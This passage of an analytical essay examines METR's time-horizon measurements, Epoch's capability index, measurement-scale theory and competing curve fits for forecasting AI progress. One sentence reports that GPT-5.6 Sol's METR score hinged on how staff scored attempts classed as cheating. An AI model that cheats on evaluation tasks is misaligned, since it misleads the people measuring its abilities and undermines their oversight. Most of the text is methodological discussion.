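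The interval covers the luck of which tasks METR happened to include, but it leaves out the choices that METR made in analysing them. METR's own analysis of Opus 4.6 found that most reasonable alternatives gave a shorter 50% horizon:

| Way of analysing the same runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| The same steepness *β* for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
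| Leaving out tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| Leaving out public tasks and correcting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

All of these lie inside the published interval, but most are near the bottom. METR found that the shared steepness predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard method did, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this.

Leaving out the public tasks makes such a difference because of a handful of RE-Bench problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 passed 0% to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR suspects the result shows how far a few tasks can move the figure.

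Errors in the estimated task lengths also push the top of the scale upwards. Among many noisy estimates, the largest tend to be too large, so the longest tasks are probably somewhat shorter than METR estimates. To judge the effect, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The result is very uncertain, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

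In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart had no horizons for several other new models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says the update includes much longer tasks, and cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The reported doubling time was about 3.6 months.

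### What Witkin and Marcus object to

Some critics think METR measures the wrong thing, and that greater precision would not fix this. In *Against the METR graph*, the essayist Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He considers the tasks unrealistic because they involve no other agents, rarely limit resources and seldom penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR took its human completion times from a very small, biased sample of its staff's peers.

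In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the tasks and much of the work but objects to the vertical axis. He thinks it is a mistake to measure a task's difficulty by the time a person needs to do it, and to rate a system by the tasks it gets right only half the time. He also complains that METR's blog and tweets left out the careful qualifications in its technical report.

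In his note, Kwa responds to criticism in general, without naming either critic. He agrees that many people overstate the precision of the horizons and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. He also agrees that the tasks are tidier than real work, and he expects them to favor AI because a computer can grade them, and companies train models on problems of that kind. He accepts that the people METR timed are not the fastest. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish sooner, which would make the horizons shorter.

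He defends the rate of improvement. In his view, what mattered was the slope and the date at which the line reaches one month, not the exact horizon of any particular model. This answers some of the objections well. If METR's people were all three times slower than the right comparison group, every horizon would be three times too long. Correcting this would move every point on a logarithmic chart down by the same distance, so the line would keep its slope. The forecast date for a month-long horizon would be later by log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about seven months at the pace measured since 2023.

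Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days at 80% success, against 207 days at 50%, which also partly answers Marcus's complaint about the 50% standard. But the two figures are less independent than they look because, as Kwa acknowledges, both come from the same two-parameter curve. If Naam is right that the 80% horizons have recently grown more slowly than METR's trend implied, the choice of success rate now also affects the slope of the trend.

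The evidence favours METR's use of human time as a measure of difficulty on its own tasks, but favours Marcus on other tasks. Across METR's original set, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in how often models succeeded. Pay ought to reflect hours of work fairly well, but when OpenAI tested models on a set of freelance programming jobs, it found no correlation between what a job paid and whether a model could do it. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

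### What could tilt the line

The slope is more certain than any single horizon because the errors in different models' horizons are correlated. If METR chooses tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the error largely cancels when models are compared. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues say they trust the trend more than any point on it.

An error in only one model's horizon changes the slope of the trend line less than it changes that horizon. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours in February 2026. That is about 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. The doubling time would be 5.6 months if Opus 4.6's horizon were 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, and 3.5 months if it were 66 hours, the top. So the horizon is uncertain by a factor of 13, but the doubling time by only a factor of 1.6.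 A line fitted to many models would change even less.

An error that grows with task length is more serious, and Witkin's complaint about the sample would matter if the bias grew in this way. Kwa replies that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or roughly 13 doublings, so even errors linked to length would change the doubling time little. If the human times were right for the shortest tasks and three times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily between them, the true span would be about 11.7 doublings instead of 13.3, and a doubling time of seven months would become about eight.

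The reply is weaker for the recent trend, which covers fewer doublings. If GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes were right but Opus 4.6's should have been 4 hours instead of 12, the doubling time between them would be 5.9 months instead of 4.7. Kwa reports a similar warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham: since most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, a consistent mistake in the estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Consistent with this warning, METR's correction for errors in task lengths made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, but lowered that of Opus 4.6 by about a third.

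Nguyen and Fithian found another distortion among shorter tasks. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, but they found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard. Curves that allowed for this predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. The estimates for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals. These models are from the start of the recent trend, the period that gives the fastest doubling times.

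They warn that the same thing could happen beyond 30 hours, where METR's older tasks end. Difficulty might level off again, so that models pass several doublings quickly, or it might rise more steeply. Nobody can tell from the shorter tasks which will happen, and a straight line fitted to human time would not show the change.

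## Can we say how fast capability itself is growing?

METR's time horizons curve upwards ever more steeply when plotted in hours on a linear scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks, has risen in something closer to a straight line. Lewis (2026), writing as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argues in *General capability* that the two charts are essentially the same picture on different axes, and that neither axis measures capability. Even if METR knew every horizon to the minute, he would still doubt that doubling the horizon doubles anything we would call capability.

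### What a ranking cannot show

If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths exam and another gets 4, the first has 50% more marks, but we wouldn't say she is 50% better at maths. The marks show only that she is probably better. As a measure of ability, they form an ordinal scale, which ranks pupils but doesn't measure how far apart they are.

Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal steps are equal differences in temperature. The rise from 20°C to 30°C is half the rise from 100°C to 120°C, and it is also half in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 36). But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the point where water freezes. Kelvin starts at absolute zero, so it is a ratio scale, and 20°C is about 3.5% hotter than 10°C when measured in kelvins.

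This classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies it to AI:

| Scale | Changes that keep its meaning | Comparisons it supports | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Anything that preserves the order | Better or worse | Place on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Sizes of gaps | A "hypothetical" capability score |
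| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | How many times greater | Training time, energy use |

To call progress steady or accelerating, we have to compare the sizes of gains, which requires at least an interval scale. Suppose three models come out a year apart and score 1, 2 and 4. The gains are 1 and then 2, so progress seems to be accelerating. If we replace each score with its base-2 logarithm, the scores become 0, 1 and 2, and progress looks steady. If we instead replace each score *s* with −1/*s*, they become −1, −0.5 and −0.25, and progress looks like it is slowing down. All three scales put the models in the same order, so if the order is all we know, we have no reason to prefer one scale to another. Saying that one model is "twice as capable" as another also requires a true zero.

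The problem arises even in chess, where results are easy to measure. The usual rating, Elo, is a logarithm of playing strength, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 100 points every year is improving linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, concludes that it is unclear which description of chess progress is better.

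### How Epoch builds a single score

Epoch's method resembles item response theory, a family of statistical models that explain people's answers to test questions by what Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* calls "latent traits", such as knowledge, which nobody can observe directly. The models estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. Epoch does this with AI models in place of people and whole benchmarks in place of questions. Its formula is

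score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Turning the formula round gives the capability that a score implies:

*C* − *D* = ln(score / (1 − score)) / *α*.

On a benchmark with a slope *α* of 1, a model that scores 88% is ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 27% is about 1 unit below it, since ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1. The two models are therefore about 3 units apart. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them only about 1.5 units apart.

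The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the curve is steep. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that such a benchmark is very sensitive, but only over a narrow range.

Benchmarks can be compared through models that have been tested on more than one of them. According to the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, the original GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 1% on a mock version of a competition for strong high-school students. GPT-4.1 scored 38% on the mock competition and 6% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. Epoch's software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all such scores at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method,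 used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

The zero and the unit of the capability scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty score leaves every prediction unchanged, as does doubling all the scores and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Epoch does treat differences between scores as meaningful. It calls the scale linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but it adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI.

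### Why Lewis rejects the scale

Lewis distinguishes between a test result, what the test measures, and what people care about. A 100-metre time measures running speed, which is almost exactly what we mean by being fast, so someone who takes twice as long is about half as fast. Speed also helps footballers, but their ability doesn't rise in proportion to it. A loose connection is enough to rank players, because the one with the better result is probably the better player, but we can say how much better only if the result tracks what we care about almost perfectly.

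He first objects to ECI's use of the logistic function. It makes a rise in benchmark score from 50% to 73% count as much as a rise from 88% to 95%, since each is one unit when the slope is 1. A straight line would make the first rise count about three times as much. The data don't show which function is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fit slightly better on one measure (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864) and slightly worse on others.

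Lewis thinks the choice of curve matters little for the broad picture. He is more worried about Epoch's assumption that the same shape of curve, shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark. He doubts this, and without that assumption the data would determine only the order of the models.

A gap in ECI has no fixed meaning, even as a measure of success on benchmark questions, because benchmarks have different slopes. If every slope were 1, each unit of capability would multiply a model's odds of a correct answer by e, about 2.7, on easy and hard questions alike. ECI would then be an interval scale of benchmark success, but Lewis doubts that such success is proportional to ability at, say, mathematics.

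Epoch's claim about impressiveness is also hard to check, because there is no independent measure of impressiveness. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* included older models, it put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about 1 unit and the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 0.6, although many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump feel smaller, or that scarce data made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis thinks the gaps are artefacts of the formula.

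### Benchmarks made for the models of the day

People design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the benchmarks change as the models do. Lewis illustrates the danger with an index that counts how many times a new model has taken first place. The index rises by 1 if a company releases one greatly improved model, but by 100 if the company reaches the same capability through a hundred small upgrades.

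ECI is far better than this, but Lewis suspects it has a milder version of the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the index began to rise nearly twice as fast in spring 2024, and METR's trend also seemed to speed up that year. The two findings may not confirm each other, however, because 2024 also brought many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. These suited the new reasoning models, which were trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones.

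METR's task set similarly shifts from single programming steps to longer projects. A model must get many steps right in a row to finish a project, so a small improvement at each step greatly raises its chance of finishing. Both charts could therefore bend upwards at about the same time even if the models improved at a steady rate.

The evidence is far from conclusive, as he says. The newer benchmarks may really be steeper, in which case Epoch's method correctly allows for this and the acceleration is real. But his argument weakens the case for treating the two charts as independent evidence.

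### Linear on one chart, exponential on the other

A simple formula connects the two charts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that

time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

predicts METR's horizons fairly well from Epoch's original capability units (R² = 0.85). Each additional 0.19 units doubles the horizon, because ln 2 / 3.69 ≈ 0.19. A model series that gains capability units at a steady rate therefore has exponentially growing time horizons. The same models produce a straight line on one chart and a steep curve on the other.

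Lewis suggests that the time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. Psychologists do find that completion times form roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If so, steady growth in an AI's ability would produce the exponential growth observed in how long the tasks it can do take people.

If hours are the right measure of capability, then capability is growing exponentially, which Lewis thinks has absurd consequences. By METR's estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the 426 minutes gained in that one update were a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is uncertain, but a precise one would raise the same problem, because any quantity that keeps doubling gains as much in its latest doubling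 as in its whole earlier history.

Measured in doublings, growth in time horizon is linear. The time horizon doubled about 6.2 times between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and Opus 4.5, then 1.3 times between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

This objection relies on intuitions about how big an advance was, which Lewis admits could be wrong. Our sight and hearing respond roughly to the logarithm of brightness and loudness, and our sense of ability may work similarly. He also grants that people can sometimes compare gaps without a proper scale. For example, most would agree that the difference in how democratic two countries are is larger between the United States and North Korea than between the United States and Iceland. *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) discusses such in-between scales. They allow some comparisons of very unequal gaps, but they can't show whether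 progress sped up by a third.

### Hours and intelligence

Lewis's argument is strongest against claims about intelligence or capability in general. To check that equal steps on a scale are equal amounts of something, we need another way to measure it. Early thermometers had this problem because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so they gave slightly different temperatures. Physicists could calibrate against fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and eventually had a theory of heat. AI researchers have no such theory and few fixed points, and some of their measures show linear growth while others show exponential growth.

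An hour of human work, by contrast, has a meaning outside the test, because employers pay for it and managers plan with it. Hours are also a ratio scale, so whether "the 50% time horizon doubled" is true doesn't depend on anyone's view of intelligence. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026), an earlier version of this complaint, makes an exception for METR's horizons for this reason. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) likewise gives working hours as an example of a unit that makes comparisons with people more meaningful. The number of hours depends on who does the work, but if the ratio between slow and fast workers' times is constant, the doubling time is the same for both.

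The time horizon is a misleading measure of intelligence. Ord compares it to an engineer's mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a machine stops failing. An AI with an infinite horizon would complete the kinds of task in METR's set with perfect reliability, however long they were, but it could still be poor at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

A forecast of a score or a task length needs no universal scale either. Suppose the task length is 1 hour, then 2, then 4, at yearly intervals. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic axis predicts 8 hours next year, while repeating the latest gain in hours predicts 6. The two forecasts assume that different patterns will continue, and next year's measurement will show which was closer. A commenter on Lizka's post defended the rule that "straight lines remain straight", even on an axis that someone has warped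 to make the past look straight. Only the record of such forecasts can show whether the rule is good.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* goes too far in advising against extending trend lines on most benchmarks. A forecast that models will solve 80% of FrontierMath by some date is clear and can prove right or wrong, though reaching 80% would not necessarily mean that mathematics was 80% automated.

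### Comparisons that need only dates

Several useful questions can still be answered because they depend only on when something happened. Changing the capability scale without changing the order of the models doesn't affect the date on which a model first passed a given test, or how many months later a rival company's model passed it. "Company B is five months behind" is therefore a sounder statement than "company B is 8% less capable", provided that one company's models aren't better at some things and worse at others. Sometimes they are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

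Ord points out that some claims about extreme growth also hold after a change of scale. A quantity can grow superexponentially even if its logarithm does not. But if a quantity rises without limit as a certain date approaches, so does its logarithm. Switching to a scale with a ceiling can remove this kind of growth, as when an infinite time between failures becomes a score of 100%.

This distinction affects how a safety rule would apply. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes an Anthropic rule that applies if the company sees or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Ordinary exponential growth has a constant rate when measured in ECI points, but its rate in hours of time horizon doubles every few months even without help from AI.

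The rule makes sense on any scale if it compares how long the same advance takes. If AI's help lets a company go from one level to the next in six months instead of twelve, progress between those levels is twice as fast, whatever numbers we assign to them. But nobody can observe how long the advance would have taken without that help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes to estimate the normal rate by fitting a trend line to each company's past benchmark scores, which it considers the only workable option at present. The past scores cover lower levels than the new ones, so the comparison assumes that a point gained then was worth as much as a point gained now, which Lewis denies.

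## Which curve do the data support?

When measurements are rough, curves of quite different shapes can fit them about equally well, but their forecasts may be years apart. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, calculates how far apart the forecasts are for time horizons.

### Four curves through the same points

METR estimates each model's horizon separately and then draws a line through the results. The post's author instead estimated the models' abilities, the difficulty of the tasks and the growth of ability over time together. In this analysis, difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the human time a task needs, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows it using the data.

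The author tried four shapes for the growth of ability. Ability here corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so the straight line is exponential growth in hours and the quadratic, which bends upwards, is superexponential. A power law can bend either way, and the saturating curve is a sigmoid. All four fit METR's data about equally well. These are the dates at which each curve reaches two 50% horizons, with 95% intervals:

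| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

A forecaster at the AI Futures Project estimates that an AI would need a 125-year horizon to replace a company's programmers. The linear and quadratic curves give dates 10 months apart for the one-month horizon and 31 months apart for the 125-year one.

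Even the linear curve reaches a one-month time horizon after autumn 2027, the date METR's doubling time gave for a 167-hour working month. Both use a doubling time of 4.3 months, so the post probably counts every hour in a month, about 730. That adds about two doublings, or nine months.

The author also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, which goes to infinity on a particular date. The estimated date hardly moved from the range the author had assumed at the start, so METR's data contain almost no information about when such a date would come.

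The data did count against slowing growth, at least among power laws, where the best-fitting curves bent upwards. Kwa commented that METR's record goes back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit all of it best. When the author then added the older models, the four curves still fit about equally well, but the record now had a visible kink in 2024 that no single smooth curve fit properly.

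The intervals in the table are too narrow, as the author acknowledges, because the analysis treats METR's human times as exact. The forecast date for 80% success depends as much on how 80% success is defined as on the choice of curve. On the linear curve, a model reaches 80% on a one-month task of average difficulty in February 2029, but on a randomly chosen one-month task in October 2030, because unusually hard tasks pull down the average success rate. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, suspected that the author had counted errors in METR's estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty, which would make this gap too wide.

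### Testing the curves on later data

A curve with more parameters can always get closer to the points it was fitted to, so a better test is to hide the later points and see which curve predicts them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this with eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

The procedure is called expanding-window cross-validation. Suppose a measure has twelve data points in order of date. The researchers fit a curve to the first five and record how badly it predicts the later ones. They repeat this with the first six, then the first seven, and so on until the data run out. The average error shows how accurately that type of curve would have predicted later results. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors on predictions up to six months ahead.

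It used four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual data. Progress had sped up on the first three. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

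WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained them for. But its data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

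This is good evidence that METR's horizons began doubling faster around 2024. It is much weaker evidence about what comes next, because several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. The two lines imply that horizons will keep doubling at the new, constant pace, while the curves imply that the pace will keep rising. The test also covered only about two years of forecasts, with one big change of pace in the middle, so it favoured any curve that could fit a single speed-up. Nobody forecasting in early 2024 could have drawn the second line, because OpenAI did not release the first reasoning model, o1-preview, until that September.

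### The case that growth is about to level off

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania interpret the same speed-up as a sign that progress may soon stall. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dated February 2026, fits a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest being GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025. In the fitted curve, the inflection point falls on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's date.

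According to the three researchers, Kwa and colleagues also estimated a sigmoid but put its inflection point far in the future. METR calls the sigmoid a poor fit because the horizons have shown no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve gives little information about its ceiling.

Ge and his colleagues' sigmoid had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. But they measured the errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Predicting 15 minutes for a model whose horizon is 5 then counts the same as predicting 170 for one whose horizon is 160, though the first prediction is off by 1.6 doublings and the second by less than a tenth of one. Fitting in minutes therefore gives most of the weight to the few newest models and almost none to the years of growth before them. Ge and his colleagues accept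 that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

Their second model is more interesting because it includes a reason for the slowdown. It splits capability into the base model's ability and the boost from reasoning, and multiplies the two:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning).

Base ability and reasoning each follow their own sigmoid over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, companies improved base models by scaling up data and model size until that became too expensive, and gains from reasoning then came soon enough to keep overall capability rising.

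The paper proves that a product of staggered sigmoids can look exponential for a long time. Suppose we multiply three technologies, each of which grows at the same exponential rate before its own inflection point and hardly at all afterwards. The product grows at three times that rate, then twice, then once, and then stops. This simplified case cannot explain the acceleration that Epoch AI found, because its growth on a logarithmic scale can only slow down. The fitted model can explain it because reasoning arrives partway through and adds a new burst of growth.

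Later models have ruled out the single sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which this one places in June 2025. METR's estimates for the models released on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4, so the ceiling must be a little over three hours. Seven weeks before the paper's date, METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same set of tasks. The interval for that estimate included three hours, but the interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, did not. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

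The two-part model is harder to dismiss. Its forecast and METR's stay close together until about July 2026, so AI models released before then can't be used to choose between them. After that, the reasoning term can add at most one more doubling, because it is already halfway to its ceiling in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released around that time, could support either forecast, because the result of METR's evaluation (2026) depended heavily on how staff treated attempts they classed as cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The lower figure is slightly below Opus 4.6's and would fit a plateau.

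The horizon of about a working week reported for GPT-6 Astra later in the year suggests continued growth, but Naam observed that the 80% horizons rose much more slowly than expected between June and October. On balance, the evidence from late 2026 is against a plateau at 50% success, though it covers only a few months.

When the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning later in 2026, its title had changed from a question to a flat denial, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The earlier title fits the evidence better. In the February version, the researchers called continued exponential growth plausible, but argued that it would need another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning and that data on past horizons cannot show whether one is coming.

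### The case that doublings get shorter

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects the curve to bend upward instead. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it argues that an AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Such an AI would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches, so the trend must become superexponential at some point.

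In comments on the AI Futures Project blog, its forecasters defend this with a toy model of two workers. Suppose a person gets 1 unit of work done per hour, while an AI starts 10 units ahead, thanks to its knowledge, but adds only 0.5 units per hour. The person catches up after

10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 hours,

so the AI is the better choice for any task shorter than that. Now let the AI's rate rise by 0.1 each year. The catch-up point moves to 25 hours, then 33, 50 and 100, and in the fifth year the person never catches up. The AI improved steadily throughout, and its horizon still went to infinity on a definite date.

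A physicist objected on the same blog that no finite system can have an infinite horizon. He argued that progress on a hard problem tends to level off as a person or machine runs out of ideas, so the straight lines in the toy model are unrealistic. He also thought an AI would be superhuman long before its horizon became infinite, since a software engineer does perhaps ten years of pure engineering in a career. Chess programs passed people long ago and have kept improving, but their ratings are still finite.

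The toy model also defines the horizon differently from METR. In the toy model, it is the longest task on which the AI beats a person, whereas METR's is the longest task on which the AI succeeds half the time, regardless of how well people do. For METR's horizon to become infinite, an AI would have to succeed half the time on tasks of any length, which people can't do either.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures a human-relative horizon, using the success rates of the people METR paid to attempt its tasks. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The post also compares an exponential with a hyperbola using Akaike weights, which add up to 1 across the curves and favor those that fit well with few parameters. The hyperbola's weight was 0.99 for the human-relative horizon and 0.45 for METR's.

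A theoretical argument and some data therefore support the upward bend for one measure, but the curves are nearly tied for the most widely quoted measure. According to the post, which left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the weights are very sensitive to which models are included. The human standard is also low. METR's testers had poor incentives to finish long tasks, and the curve fitted to their results gives them a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks. An AI that beats them at every task length might still be worse than a motivated professional.

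### How much one parameter matters

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) was the group's first attempt to quantify the bend. It estimated when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task their best engineers do, but much faster and more cheaply. It gave roughly 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of this model in June 2025. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, such a curve reaches infinity after 45 months, before the end of 2029. This date doesn't depend on the starting horizon or on the horizon a superhuman coder needs. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

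titotal also ran the model backwards. The version that included help from AI in research implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had himself estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. Finally, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three parameters. They were nearly indistinguishable over the data, but one reached infinity by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

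Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted several of these points, and a revised version no longer fixed the shrinkage at exactly 10%. His group still thought a flawed model was worth publishing because others could then see where its dates came from and criticise them. That is a reasonable defence of publishing the model, but it adds no evidence for the 10% figure.

The group replaced the model in December 2025. The new one links horizons to effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency), and its first milestone is an Automated Coder that could replace a company's whole coding staff. With Lifland's settings, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Most of the change came from revised assumptions, chiefly about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, and less came from new data on AI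 progress.

The new model has 33 parameters. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa writes that one of them, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

A simplified calculation shows why. Start from a five-hour horizon, let the first doubling take 4.3 months, and count in working hours. If each doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take 4.3 × (1 − *r*^*n*)/(1 − *r*) months. A month-long horizon is 5.1 doublings away and a 125-year horizon 15.6:

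| Each doubling takes | Time to a month | Time to 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last (*r* = 0.9) | 18 months | 35 months |
| The same time (*r* = 1) | 22 months | 67 months |
| 10% more time than the last (*r* = 1.1) | 27 months | 147 months |

Changing *r* from 0.9 to 1.1 delays a month-long horizon by nine months and a 125-year horizon by more than nine years. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate *r* precisely, partly because it is unclear what an AI would have to do to complete a three-year task and how much guidance it could have. His own eight-parameter model does not use time horizons. Its median date for the automation of 99% of AI research is 2032, although he puts little weight on the exact year.

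Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote both AI Futures models, reported that replacing the superexponential trend with an exponential one moved his date for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. An exponential trend with the faster recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030. He prefers the superexponential curve on theoretical grounds, but leans against treating the recent speed-up as evidence for it, because other benchmarks sped up at the same time, including some that nobody expects to grow superexponentially. He thinks a more likely cause is the surge in reinforcement learning since 2024, which can't continue at the same rate.

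### Six months, two years, ten years

A short calculation shows how fast two curves can separate after fitting the same past. Take three years of data, about as much as METR has had since GPT-4, and suppose the logarithm of the horizon really follows a parabola that bends gently upwards. Let *x* be the time from the middle of the record, in units of a year and a half, so that the data run from −1 to 1. The gap between the parabola and the best straight line is then

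*c*(*x*² − 1/3).

Suppose the gap is never more than half a doubling over the period the data cover, which makes *c* = 0.75. Half a doubling is a factor of 1.4, and METR's interval for a single recent model can span a factor of four or more, so the gap would go unnoticed. The parabola is then ahead by 1.1 doublings six months after the data end, 3.8 after two years, and 44 after ten years.

The choice of curve therefore matters little for a six-month forecast. Unless growth stops abruptly, a straight line on the logarithmic chart should predict the horizon to within a factor of two or three. This also makes it hard to tell from such a forecast which curve is right, because a gap of one doubling between the curves is no bigger than the uncertainty about a single model's horizon.

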